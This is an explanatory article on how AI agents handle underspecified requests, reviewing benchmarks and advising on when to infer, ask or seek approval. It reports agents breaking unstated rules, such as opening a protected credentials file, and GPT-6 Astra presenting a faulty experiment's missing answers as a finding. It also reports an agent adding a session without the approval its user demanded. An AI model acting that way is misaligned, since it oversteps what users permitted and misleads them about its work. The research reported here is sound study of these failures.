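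The researchers attributed two thirds of these failures to too little clarification, another 27% to satisfying only some of the owner's preferences, and 4% to trouble operating the phone. But asking more questions didn't guarantee a better result. Seed 2.0 Pro asked roughly twice as many as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and succeeded less often.

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of how much missing information hurts agents' performance. Its 516 tasks were made by altering complete tasks in nine simulated apps in one or more of three ways. The changes could make a request ambiguous (the user wants to return "the shirt" after buying several), make it impossible (the size the user wants is out of stock), or make it need approval (a price has risen). The agent has no log of the user's past from which to infer habits.

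The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded on 48.6% of the tasks, and on only 35.7% of those that combined several alterations. Most of the difficulty lay in finding out what the user knew. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 41.8% of the tasks, but on 78.1% when given the user's answers at the start, not far below the 85.3% it achieved on the original tasks. When the simulated user refused to answer, its success rate fell to 12.8%.

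Agents sometimes failed even after the user answered their questions. Some followed the user's reply but forgot a requirement from the original request. Others asked several questions at once and applied an answer to the wrong one.

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers food delivery, local services and travel tasks for 56 invented users, who have more than 2,000 preferences between them. Some of these preferences change as the tasks go on. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, attempted each task four times. It succeeded in 50.3% of its attempts but got all four right on only 33.7% of tasks, so an assistant could easily fail at a request it had handled correctly before.

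The models scored higher when given each user's true preferences, but the DeepSeek and Claude models still averaged only 52.7% and 51.2%, and most other families did worse. A common mistake was to choose a popular or highly rated item over one that suited the user.

The answers helped a lot in *AppWorld-UL* but little here. The two benchmarks tested different models, but they also provided different kinds of information. An answer in *AppWorld-UL* usually identifies the right choice, such as which of two notes to attach. With a preference such as avoiding spicy food because of a stomach condition, the agent still has to apply it to a menu and weigh it against everything else the user wants. This suggests that a stored profile helps less than a reply about the case at hand.

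Agents can fall short even when the user states the goal outright. In *COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025), simulated travellers plan trips to American national parks. They give the agent constraints, such as a maximum budget, and one clear objective, such as the lowest price or the most items from a wish list. The researchers worked out every possible trip in the database to judge how good each recommendation was.

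GPT-5 met all the constraints in 86.9% of tasks, but found one of the best 10% of acceptable trips in only 58.0%. The gap tended to grow as tasks required more searching. When one traveller wanted the cheapest five-day trip at any time in August, Claude Sonnet 4 checked flights on only two sets of dates and booked a hotel stay that didn't match the flights.

These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may search more thoroughly. The distinction still matters, because "cheapest" was a clear request and asking the traveller another question would not have prevented an overpriced trip. The traveller may also never learn that a cheaper trip existed, because the one they got was acceptable.

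### Results for newer models

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which are newer than any in *iPrefBench*. A language model rewrote 74 web tasks with complete instructions, putting each one in the words of four invented people from a set of 44 that included experts, retirees, young adults and busy professionals. The agent saw only the rewritten request but could ask questions.

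On average, the models met 68.9% of a task's requirements with the original instruction and 44.1% with a rewritten one. The drop persists in newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which fell from 67.5% to 43.4%.

But the explanation differs from the one in *iPrefBench*. Among the cases where a rewritten request led to a lower score, only 17% lost points solely because the user had never mentioned a requirement. In 60%, the agent worked on what the user had mentioned and got at least some of it wrong. In another 11%, the user had asked for a draft or a chance to review and the agent rightly stopped, but the automatic checker marked the task as a failure, so the scores understate how well the agents did.

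Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question didn't help, and its score on rewritten requests slipped from 43.4% to 42.1%. Showing it the user's profile didn't recover the loss either. An agent can satisfy a requirement to ask a question by asking a useless one. Across all nine models, only 24% of questions in the main experiment concerned something the user had left out. The question phase for Avery's phone probably worked better because it made the agent look for every unsettled detail, and because missing details caused more of the failures there.

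Training may improve an agent's choice of when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) reports a trained agent that asked a question for 85.6% of vague instructions. On a test that also included complete instructions, the agent judged correctly whether to ask in 84.0% of cases, the best result among the methods compared. An agent that asked every time could score high on the vague instructions alone, but not on the mixed test.

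### Which way the tests lean

Avery is probably easier to understand than a real person. Whenever the log gave weak or mixed evidence for a habit, the researchers revised the log until the habit was clear. They also turned the records of 26 apps into a single list of sentences and gave the agent all of it. An assistant that has worked for someone for years may have to rely on notes or searches instead, and in *VitaBench 2.0* Claude Opus 4.6's score dropped from 50.3% to 45.4% when it used its own notes. The scores for inferable choices are therefore likely to be too high.

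Relying on one persona could make the results too high or too low. In *KnowU-Bench*, Seed 2.0 Pro averaged 71.3% for the researcher and 48.5% for the grandmother, so a different phone owner might have changed the results for Avery's agents considerably.

The simulated Avery has an answer ready for every ask-only detail, whereas real users may not have formed a preference yet. This makes questions look more useful than they are, and the 53.8% success rate after the question phase is probably too high. Avery also never gets annoyed or ignores a message. But Avery never volunteers anything. A real user asked "What time?" might reply "Half past seven, and there'll be three of us", which would help the agent book the right table even if it had not asked how many people were coming.

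Simulated users may also be too thorough when they write the request themselves, as they do in *PersonaCUABench*. *PersonaCUABench* cites a study that replaced the simulated customers in another benchmark with 451 people. The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than the people, and gave more complete information at the start. Real requests may therefore leave out more than the rewritten ones in *PersonaCUABench* did.

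The researchers deliberately left gaps in Avery's requests, so the failure rates don't measure how often ordinary errands go wrong. For details an agent could learn only by asking, they chose answers that differed from the app's preset values where possible, so that an agent couldn't succeed by accepting the presets. This choice makes silent defaults look more harmful than they usually are, because in real life a preset, such as a table for two, is often right. The test may also make the question phase look more useful than it would be in practice, since everyday requests have fewer real gaps and an agent that asks before every errand would ask more unnecessary questions.

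The scoring is also stricter than most users would be. Each open detail has one intended value, but someone who wanted dinner at half past seven might be happy with seven. Every detail also counts equally towards full success, so booking the wrong seat fails a task just as booking the wrong week does. An agent that sensibly guessed the minor details and saved its questions for the important ones would lose points for doing so.

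## Whether technical tasks are better specified

In most tests of programming agents, as in the tests on Jordan Avery's phone, researchers created the gaps in the requests, so the tests can't show whether people leave more gaps in errands than in technical work. Misread intent could show up more often in everyday tasks because technical requests have fewer harmful gaps, because agents can fill the gaps in technical requests more easily, or because users notice fewer of the resulting mistakes in technical work.

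### What a repository records

Programming tasks are clearly easier to specify in some ways. A repository, where a team keeps a program and its history, holds the existing code, its tests and usually some documentation. A developer who reports a bug doesn't have to explain how the program works now or which other parts depend on the faulty code, because the agent can look. An assistant arranging lunch with Dana can learn much less from a calendar and old mail.

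In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how far agents can get on this kind of evidence. They took 500 real reports of bugs and other problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of programming agents, and had a language model write a shorter, vaguer version of each. Agents worked from the full report, from the vague one, or from the vague one with the option of questioning a simulated user who had read the full report.

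Some agents asked the simulated user which files to change, although they could have found the files by searching the code. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 67% of the tasks where it got the file locations and 61% of those where it didn't, so the locations made little difference for it. The weaker DeepSeek-V2 solved 13% with the locations and 5% without them. When Claude Sonnet 4 had only the vague report and nobody to ask, it explored the code at length and tried several fixes. Both models are now old, and newer ones should be even better at finding such details.

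A program can also be tested without asking the user anything. In SWE-bench Pro, a harder variant of the same benchmark, a fix succeeds if certain tests that used to fail now pass and the tests that used to pass still do. No such test can show whether Dana will enjoy the restaurant an assistant books.

This advantage is smaller than it looks, because the tests that check whether the work is correct often don't exist when someone asks for it. Developers tend to write them along with the fix. In SWE-bench, the tests come from the developers' own solution, and the agent doesn't see them. A developer who has written a complete test for a new feature has already specified much of what it should do.

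A long specification is also worth writing for a long task, since half an hour of explanation is a small part of an eight-hour programming job. A clarifying question takes relatively little time too, but the agent may find that it needs to ask one after the user has gone to do something else.

### Which gaps do harm

A request can leave out many details and still be well specified if agents can manage without them. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies missing details by what happens when agents work without them. A language model picks out pieces of information in a complete task and estimates how much each one matters and how easily an agent could guess it. The researchers then remove one or two pieces, run agents on the incomplete task several times, and record which parts of the work each run got right.

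If c is the number of successful runs and k is the number of different end results, the classes are as follows.

| Class | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | c = 0 | Agents always fail without the detail |
| Divergent | c > 0 and k > 1 | Some runs succeed, and results vary |
| Benign | c > 0 and k = 1 | Agents reliably work out the detail |

If every run fails in the same way, the researchers check whether they have accidentally created a different task. For example, deleting the ages from "find all users between 18 and 34" leaves a clear request for all users.

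For lunch with Dana, a missing email address could be outcome-critical, an unstated time would probably be divergent, and the length of the calendar reminder would be benign for most people. The classes depend on the agent as well as the task. Without the missing detail, GPT-5.2 solved none of the programming tasks labelled outcome-critical, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% when allowed three attempts at each.

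The kind of missing detail also matters. Four models solved an average of 91% of programming tasks within three attempts when the instructions were complete, 84% when they left out which file, system or version to use, and 61% when they left out what to produce. These groups are small and some tasks lacked both kinds of information, but the pattern makes sense. An agent can search a repository for a file, but the repository may contain nothing about a change the user has only just thought of.

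Vague wording can do more harm than leaving a detail out. One office task called for a spreadsheet with a sky-blue header and centred text. Pu and colleagues tried deleting such details and, separately, replacing them with phrases like "a specific shade of blue". Across 13 office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 29.6% of the versions with deletions and 19.2% of those with vague replacements. They suggest that agents notice a missing detail more easily, whereas a phrase like "the file" leads them to make a confident wrong guess. If so, a user who asks for "somewhere nice" may get a worse result than one who doesn't mention the restaurant.

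### Finished work that breaks the rules

Technical requests often omit rules about what the agent may do along the way. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle incomplete requests in 48 computing tasks, such as setting permissions on a folder, transcribing audio and reporting on access logs. Each task had a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Five models ran in each of four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages the information it sees. Each combination of model and harness attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

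An agent completed a task if it did the required work, and complied if it obeyed every constraint in the complete version of the task, including any it had not been shown. It succeeded only if it did both.

| What was unclear | Completion | Compliance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal, missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
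| Context, ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context, missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints, ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints, missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the goal was ambiguous or missing, task completion fell by 57.2 percentage points on average. When the constraints were ambiguous or missing, completion fell by only 2.1 points on average, but compliance fell by 73.0. With the constraints missing, agents finished slightly more tasks than they did with complete instructions, but they broke at least one rule in every task they finished.

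In the folder task, for example, an agent could set all the permissions correctly but open a protected credentials file on the way. A user who checked only the permissions would be satisfied, because nothing would alert them that the agent had opened the file. Muse also broke an unstated rule when it sold Matt Robb's keyboard, but Robb found out because a stranger came to the door.

The zero in the last row is partly due to the study's design. Huang and colleagues included tools that broke the hidden rules, then judged agents by those rules. Nobody answered the agents' questions either, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask about an unclear goal failed to complete the task.

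To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average result under complete instructions. The estimated success rate rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were. This implies that agents asked in roughly three in ten runs with a missing goal and about one in twenty with missing constraints, probably because they could continue without the constraints but not without the goal. Avery's agents similarly asked more often when the usual option was unavailable.

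The repository may show how a program works, but it is little help with constraints of this kind. A rule that nobody touches the payment system on a Friday, for example, may be known to the team but not written down. Companies can enforce some rules by withholding access, which prevents an action even if the agent doesn't understand why it is forbidden. But someone must think of the rule beforehand, and that may be the same person who left it out of the request.

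### Questions that the user cannot answer

SWE-bench Verified is evidence that technical requests can be badly specified. To create it, experts read reports from the original benchmark and removed those that were too vague or had faulty tests. Agents tested on the remaining 500 therefore receive unusually clear requests.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied 112 reports that experts had rated as badly underspecified. The reports most often left out what error had occurred, what should have happened instead and how to make the fix. (The paper's table shows error information missing from 65% of the reports, but its text gives that figure for expected behaviour.) When they removed information from clear reports, an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

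Asking a user about a bug is harder than asking about lunch, because the user may not understand the bug's cause and may be using an agent for that reason. Someone arranging lunch can usually say how long they have. A user reporting a bug can share an error message, but few could say in what order a program's internal components run. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the complete report contained the answer and the shortened one did not. Only 37% of GPT-5's questions qualified, though this measure is rough, since a real user could run a command and find out more.

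The researchers used these findings to train CLARITI, a small model that only asks questions and passes the answers to a separate programming agent. Its reward was the average of four scores:

r = ¼(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄)

Here r₁ is the share of questions whose answers are not already in the report, r₂ the share that aren't generic or repetitive, and r₃ the share that the user can answer. The last score, r₄, is higher for questions about the kinds of information that best predicted success, especially error messages. Questions that failed an early check scored zero on the later ones, so the model couldn't raise its score by asking for facts it already had.

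| Source of the questions | Tasks solved | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | – |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| No questions, but the complete report | 41.6% | – |

CLARITI and GPT-5 solved about the same number of tasks, differing by only three out of 250, but CLARITI needed 41% fewer questions. It asked about error information in 26% of its questions, compared with 10% for GPT-5. A version trained without the reward for answerable questions solved only 24.4% of the tasks, barely more than with no questions. On one task where GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano asked only useless questions, CLARITI asked none.

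Even with the complete report, the programming agent failed on 58.4% of the tasks. Better instructions alone would not have prevented those failures, so a failed programming task is poor evidence that the agent misread what the user wanted. The agent was an open model, and newer models perform better. With a stronger agent, gaps in the request would explain a larger share of the remaining failures.

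Programming agents seldom asked questions unprompted in the earlier *Ambig-SWE* experiments either. When the instructions required them to ask, the answers raised the number of tasks solved by up to 74%, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports. Vijayvargiya and colleagues note that real vague reports contain more code and error messages than their artificial ones, so the experiment probably exaggerates how much vagueness lowers agents' success rates. In the newer tests by Pu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 81% of runs on programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

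### Mistakes that exist and mistakes that people notice

Answering research questions is a technical task with no test to run at the end. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* examined two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an AI research agent. In 203 cases, a researcher read the answer and then reworded the question, and in 176 of these the final wording added information missing from the first. Of those 176 first attempts, 45% lacked limits of scope, 37% lacked precise terms, and 33% lacked preferences about the answer, with some lacking more than one.

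These figures don't show how often research questions are underspecified, because the study looked only at cases where the researcher tried again. It would have missed any researcher who was content with an answer to a slightly different question.

The study then removed details from complete questions and gave both versions to three agents. Answers usually met the original need less well when the question lacked scope or precise terms, while removing preferences did less harm. But the agents' citations supported their claims about as well as they did for the complete questions, and most answers to the incomplete questions gave no sign that anything was missing. Someone who wanted trials in adults and forgot to say so could receive a well-sourced report on patients of all ages, and might cite it without realising that it included children.

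When agents did recognise a gap, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of the four conditions, their answers lost more quality than answers from agents that noticed nothing. Agents may notice only the worst gaps, so this doesn't mean that stating an assumption does harm. A stated assumption at least gives the reader a chance to object.

Everyday tasks could therefore seem to expose more misread intent even if technical ones contain more of it. If m is the share of tasks in which the result differs from the user's intent, and d is the chance that the user notices, then

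share of tasks with a noticed mismatch = m × d

Suppose 10% of lunches and 30% of home networks differ from what the user wanted. If users notice nine out of ten bad lunches but only one in five bad networks, they will find fault with 9% of the lunches and 6% of the networks. Lunch will seem harder to delegate, although networks go wrong three times as often. So m can't be estimated from complaints alone, and most stories about personal agents are complaints.

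These numbers are invented, but a mismatch in technical work can be very hard for the user to see. *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work from Surge AI, which supplies data to AI developers, describes a client called Anna who moved out of her condo in August 2024. She asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would satisfy the residence rule for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit, because she would have lived there for at least two of the five years before the sale. It didn't mention that she would stop meeting this condition around the end of August 2027, which she would surely want to know in case the sale was delayed. An accountant might have noticed the omission at once, but Anna had no reason to suspect that the answer was incomplete.

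### When the judge is an expert

People notice technical mistakes more easily when they know how to do the work they delegated. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. It judged the results by the standards it applies to its employees (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it. The researchers had dropped one basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try.

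In November, Hong (2026) reported on six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores. High benchmark scores therefore did not guarantee work that expert graders would accept.

In one of the October failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set too low a limit on how much text they could produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Epoch's researchers recognised that the set-up was faulty, but a reader who had never run such an experiment might have taken this for an interesting result.

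This is good evidence that experts find many faults in technical work, but only indirect evidence of how much their expertise helps them find those faults, because no outsiders graded the same work. The failures also include both inability and misread intent. The pilot experiment was mostly botched, like the 72 eggs. A graphic by Fable 5.1 is closer to misread intent. The model had seen many examples of Epoch's style but made a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. Most people could probably see the clutter without training in statistics.

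Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. Both everyday and technical tasks include work of each kind. For example, an everyday task like getting a refund has a clear result, while a professional task like designing a chart in a house style is loosely specified. Comparing only these two could easily make everyday tasks look better specified.

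### Why the failure rates cannot be subtracted

The claim would be easier to judge if researchers had given the same agents everyday errands and technical jobs, and measured misread intent the same way in both. We know of no such study, though one may exist. The closest is *LHAW*, which applies one method to three kinds of work, none of them personal errands. The table shows the average share of tasks that the models solved within three attempts.

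| Kind of work | Complete task | Details removed | Points lost | Share of successes lost | Tasks with an outcome-critical gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using online tools | 96% | 44% | 52 | 54% | 50% |
| Office work | 66% | 30% | 36 | 55% | 47% |
| Programming | 91% | 73% | 18 | 20% | 31% |

Missing details seem to affect programming far less than the other two kinds of task. But Pu and colleagues chose how many tasks of each class to include. In the office work, removing details produced an outcome-critical gap in 146 of 233 attempts (63%), but such gaps make up only 47% of the final set.

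A rough correction shows how much the selection matters. In the tasks with online tools, models solved about 10% of those with outcome-critical gaps, 65% of those with divergent gaps and 94% of those with benign ones. The programming set has 31, 34 and 35 tasks in these classes. If the online-tool set had the same mix, the models would have solved

0.31 × 10 + 0.34 × 65 + 0.35 × 94 ≈ 58%

of its tasks instead of 44%. The loss would be 38 points rather than 52, so the choice of tasks accounts for 14 of the 34 points that separate online tools from programming. Some of the remaining 20 may come from the clues in a repository, which would support the claim. But the researchers also selected the original tasks by different rules, and an agent could pass an online-tool task with 75% of the work correct, whereas a program had to pass every test.

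Results from separate benchmarks are even harder to compare. In AppWorld-UL, the test with nine simulated everyday apps, altering the tasks lowered GPT-5.5's success rate by 43.5 points, from 85.3% to 41.8%. In the CLARITI experiments, incomplete reports lowered the programming agent's success rate by 19.2 points, from a starting rate of 41.6% on complete reports. GPT-5.5's drop was more than twice as large in points, but its starting rate was also about twice as high. The two lost similar shares of their original successes, 51% for GPT-5.5 and 46% for the programming agent. The benchmarks also used different models, kinds of gap and tests of success.

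No adjustment to these figures would show how often ordinary people leave such gaps. A fair comparison would have the same people delegate errands and technical jobs from their own lives, in their own words, to the same agent. They would first report what they disliked about each result. An expert in that kind of task would then review the result with them and point out anything they had missed, such as Anna's deadline. The first reports would show how many mismatches people notice, and the reviews would give a better idea of how many exist.

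## How an assistant should infer, ask and confirm

Besides guessing or asking, an assistant that receives an underspecified request can draft an invitation without sending it, reserve a table that it can cancel later, or act and tell the user what it assumed. These options take different amounts of the user's time and suit different kinds of missing information.

| Move | Gap it suits | Typical failure |
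|---|---|---|
| Act on a standing preference | Inferable details | The habit has changed, or this occasion is an exception |
| Act and state the assumption | Inferable details that are cheap to correct | The user reads the message too late |
| Prepare a draft or a tentative hold | Ask-only details, and details that depend on other people | The hold expires, or other people see it |
| Offer two or three options | Preferences the user has not formed yet | The best option is not among them |
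| Ask one question | Ask-only details | The user has no answer, or has already given it |
| Ask for a rule | Ask-only details that keep coming up | The rule covers cases the user did not have in mind |
| Wait for approval | Costly or irreversible steps, especially ones that affect other people | The user approves without reading, or never replies |

A standing preference is the natural first choice for a detail the assistant can infer, because acting on it takes none of the user's time. But AI Engineer's *Personal agents*, a guide for developers, warns against treating a preference as permission. Knowing that a user prefers afternoon meetings helps an assistant rank the free slots. It doesn't show that the user still wants the meeting, or that the assistant may send the invitation. If the user asks for a morning slot this time, the assistant should find one and still prefer afternoons for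 other meetings.

When the evidence for a habit is weaker, the assistant can act and add a short note, such as "I booked an hour, as usual." The user only has to read the note. This works when a mistake is easy to undo, so it suits the length of a calendar entry but not the tone of an invitation.

A draft or a tentative hold lets the assistant do most of the work before the user answers. In an example from AI Engineer, a hold on a meeting room expires in 15 minutes, but the user will not look at the matter for another 75. If the user's earlier instructions allow a free two-hour extension, the assistant can extend the hold once and leave the decision to the user.

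Preparation can have effects of its own, however. A hold on a shared calendar reveals information to colleagues, and a restaurant that holds a table for an undecided user may turn other diners away. The user may also change the plan while the assistant waits. Google's calendar can reject an update based on an outdated copy of an event, and the assistant should then look at the new version instead of overwriting it.

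Showing options helps users who have not formed a preference, but their choice is weak evidence of what they will want next time. Someone may take the first acceptable restaurant because looking further is tedious. Berry and colleagues suspected that PTIME's users settled for acceptable options for the same reason. AI Engineer cites simulations from 2018 in which recommendation systems learned from choices they had already influenced. People's choices could become more alike without leaving people any better off.

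Some questions should go to someone other than the user. The user can't say whether Dana is free on Tuesday and may not know whether Dana eats gluten. The assistant can settle both by sending Dana an invitation with two possible times and a question about food. But the invitation also commits the user to the plan, so the user should normally see it before it is sent.

Asking for a rule can prevent many later questions, but users easily misjudge how far the rule extends. AI Engineer describes a 2022 study in which Malkin, Wagner and Egelman had 23 pairs of people use a simulated voice assistant that offered help unprompted. Some misunderstood what they had permitted or assumed that a continuing rule would expire, and only a minority used the feature for reviewing permissions. Matt Robb's "always allow" was such a rule. A rule like "Book lunches under $40 with people I've met before, until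 March" is safer because it limits the price, the people and the period.

Approval should also be limited to a particular action. AI Engineer separates clarification, which establishes what the user means, from confirmation, which approves that action. A user who says "the Thai place" has clarified which restaurant they mean but may not have agreed to a booking. A user who approves an email to one colleague has not approved sending the same text to a mailing list.

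### An agent that stops when there is a choice

Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Morae*, studied how often agents make choices that users never notice. Four blind or low-vision people used a browser agent for a week for shopping, travel, calendars, email and other web tasks. They wrote 576 requests that the websites could fulfil, and the agent reported finishing 484 of them. Reviewers sorted these as follows:

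- 189 were correct.
- 113 were failures of execution, such as adding the "cheapest" item to the cart without sorting by price.
- 107 left out something the task needed, such as a travel date or what "best" meant for chocolate, and the agent left the field empty, kept a default or guessed.
- 75 had several options that fitted the request, such as equally cheap sparkling waters in different flavours, and the agent picked one.

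The last two groups make up 32% of the feasible requests. People wrote these requests for their own purposes, whereas most benchmarks measure gaps that researchers created. But the requests came from only four people, and reviewers decided which choices mattered, so some of the users may not have cared about those choices, such as which flavour arrived.

In follow-up interviews about some of these tasks, participants had been unaware of the alternatives in 95% of the cases where the agent chose without asking. They could not glance at the screen to see the options the agent had passed over. A sighted user who delegates a booking and goes into a meeting has much the same problem.

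Peng and colleagues then built Morae, an agent that checks at each step whether it should pause. It first carries out any steps needed to reveal the real choice. If the user wants the cheapest sparkling water, for example, it has to sort by price before it can tell whether two products tie. It then writes questions about what remains unclear and answers each with "yes", "no", "unanswerable" or "not important". A "yes" means the user has a choice to make. Morae then pauses once it has enough detail to describe the options, gathering more first if necessary.

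During a pause, Morae shows a form with the open choices and any defaults the website has filled in. The user can change one field and leave the rest. This puts several questions and stated assumptions into one interruption.

The researchers compared Morae with simpler versions of it and with Operator, OpenAI's browser agent at the time. Half of the 256 test tasks needed a pause. An agent succeeded on these if it paused at exactly the right step, and on the others if it finished the task without pausing.

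| Agent | Pause needed | No pause needed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to pause when preferences are unclear | 18.0% | 33.1% | 25.5% |
| Checks at every step, without planning ahead | 41.1% | 27.9% | 34.5% |
| Morae | 65.6% | 44.8% | 55.2% |
| Operator | 50.8% | 55.5% | 53.1% |

Simply telling an agent to pause when in doubt worked badly. Morae was better than Operator at stopping for a choice but worse at finishing tasks that had none, so the overall result depends on the mix. If s is the share of tasks that need a pause, the two agents are equally good when

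65.6s + 44.8(1 − s) = 50.8s + 55.5(1 − s)

which gives s = 0.42. In the field study, open choices made up 32% of all feasible requests, and 49% of the ones that the agent finished without an execution failure. Either agent could therefore come out ahead in ordinary use.

Ten other blind or low-vision people tried nine tasks with each agent. They completed an average of 5.5 with Morae and 3.9 with Operator, and with Morae they made more choices that matched their preferences. But a task took an average of 129 seconds with Morae and 87 with Operator, which over the nine tasks is about four extra minutes for each additional task completed. All ten preferred Morae, although one was comfortable letting an agent carry on alone and suggested letting users set how often it pauses. The models behind both agents are now old, so the comparison is better evidence about the pause rule than about what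 current agents can do.

### A user who wants to approve everything

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do et al., 2026) describes a user who is taking a language class and tells an agent, "Always get my confirmation before you add any review session or reminder." On the second day, the agent proposes a 15-minute session in a free evening slot, waits for approval and adds it. The user repeats the rule on the third day. On the fourth, the agent adds another session without asking and reports it afterwards. The session doesn't clash with anything, and the user can delete it in seconds.

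A calculation like LookOut's might well support the agent's choice, because a mistake would do little harm and the guess is probably right, but people who read about such behaviour trusted the agent less. Thirty students and professionals read week-long logs of agents at work, imagined themselves as the user and rated their trust from 1 to 5. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an agent stopped following the user's wishes about approval, even though its work was correct. It rose by only 1.27 points when an agent started following those wishes again. In logs where the agent followed the wishes, departed from them once and then followed them again, trust began at 4.43 and ended at 3.43.

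This suggests that an assistant should treat a user's instruction to confirm as a constraint. It can calculate whether to ask when the user has given no such instruction, but it should not use that calculation to overrule one.

Participants also disliked agents that kept asking after the user had told them to go ahead, and one participant stopped trusting an agent that did this twice. But they minded this less than an agent acting without approval the user had demanded. Oh and colleagues had them choose between an agent that followed the user's wishes about approval but left out a detail, and one that did complete work but ignored those wishes. Participants chose the less complete work in 68.3% of cases when the user had demanded approval, but in only 15.0% when the user had delegated the task. The difference makes sense because a user can answer an unnecessary request for approval with one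 tap, but an unapproved action has already happened.

The participants, most of them students, were reading logs, not finding unexpected entries in their own calendars. They also knew exactly what the user had asked for, so they may have been judging whether the assistant followed instructions as much as how they would feel in the user's place.

Their answers also support preparing work at quiet times. They would have accepted unrequested help in only 26.7% of cases if it competed with what they were doing, but in 97.8% if the agent did the work overnight, even if they had to correct it in the morning. One participant preferred the agent to work during the day, because nobody can stop it at night if it starts going wrong.

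Oh and colleagues also tested agents in Proactivity-Gym, a set of ten simulated situations that each last seven to ten days. Each has three versions of the user, who differ in how much they delegate. In one, Jordan wants a monitor and a cable that together cost £160:

| Action | Reviewer | Planner | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read records and keep private notes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
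| Save a purchase plan | Ask first | Allowed | Allowed |
| Place the £160 order | Ask first | Ask first | Allowed |
| File a replacement or price-adjustment claim | Ask first | Ask first | Ask first |

Claude Opus 5 went as far as the user wanted, and no further, in 52.4% of tasks. The other models did so in 39% to 51%. The most striking mistake was failing to act when the user had delegated an action. On average, agents ended these tasks without a valid attempt in 77% of cases, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 46%. The average includes some very small models that could barely do the work. The main tests also ran without extended reasoning, but raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning above the lowest setting brought little further improvement.

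These results are compatible with *iPrefBench*, in which agents asked too few questions. An agent can both fail to ask about a detail it doesn't know and fail to act where the user has given permission. Making agents more cautious in general would therefore fix the first problem but worsen the second.

Oh and colleagues also had language models rate how much the user would trust each agent. These ratings followed the quality of the work and depended little on whether the agent had respected the user's wishes about approval. A developer who relies on such ratings could easily miss the behaviour that lost the human readers' trust.

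### When approval becomes a habit

Confirmation protects users only if they read what they approve. AI Engineer warns that repeated prompts can lead users to approve by reflex. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its programming agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

That figure sounds like habit, but users who read every prompt carefully would also approve 93% of them if 93% of the proposed actions were fine. Let b be the share of proposed actions that a careful user would refuse, and h the share of prompts that people approve without reading. If people who read a prompt always catch a bad action, then

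share approved = 1 − b(1 − h)

An approval rate of 93% means b(1 − h) = 0.07, where b is the share of proposals that are bad and h is the share of prompts users approve unread. If 7% of proposals are bad, users are reading every prompt. If 14% are bad, they approve half the prompts unread, and if 35% are bad, 80%. To find out which case applies, a developer could occasionally show a harmless test prompt that a careful user would refuse, and count how many people accept it.

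Evidence from web browsers suggests that people do not ignore every warning. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. People clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about website security certificates, but only a third of Firefox's. They clicked through about a quarter of Chrome's warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, and a tenth of Firefox's. How a warning looks and what it concerns therefore make a large difference to whether people heed it.

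An assistant should save approval requests for cases where the user might well refuse. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's guidance for its models. An agent pays the user's bills automatically but asks first if a bill's bank details have changed. The user sees few prompts, and the reason for each is obvious.

This conflicts with the wishes of someone who wants to approve everything. If the language student has approved thirty review sessions in a row, they may approve the next one without thinking. The assistant could reasonably offer once to follow a narrower rule, such as adding sessions of up to 15 minutes to free evening slots without asking. If the student declines, it should keep asking for approval for each session.

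### Arranging lunch with Dana

Suppose an assistant receives the request to "set up lunch with Dana next week" and can read the user's mail and calendar, including the four earlier lunches with Dana. It could proceed like this:

1. List the open details. These are the original ten plus the purpose of the lunch.
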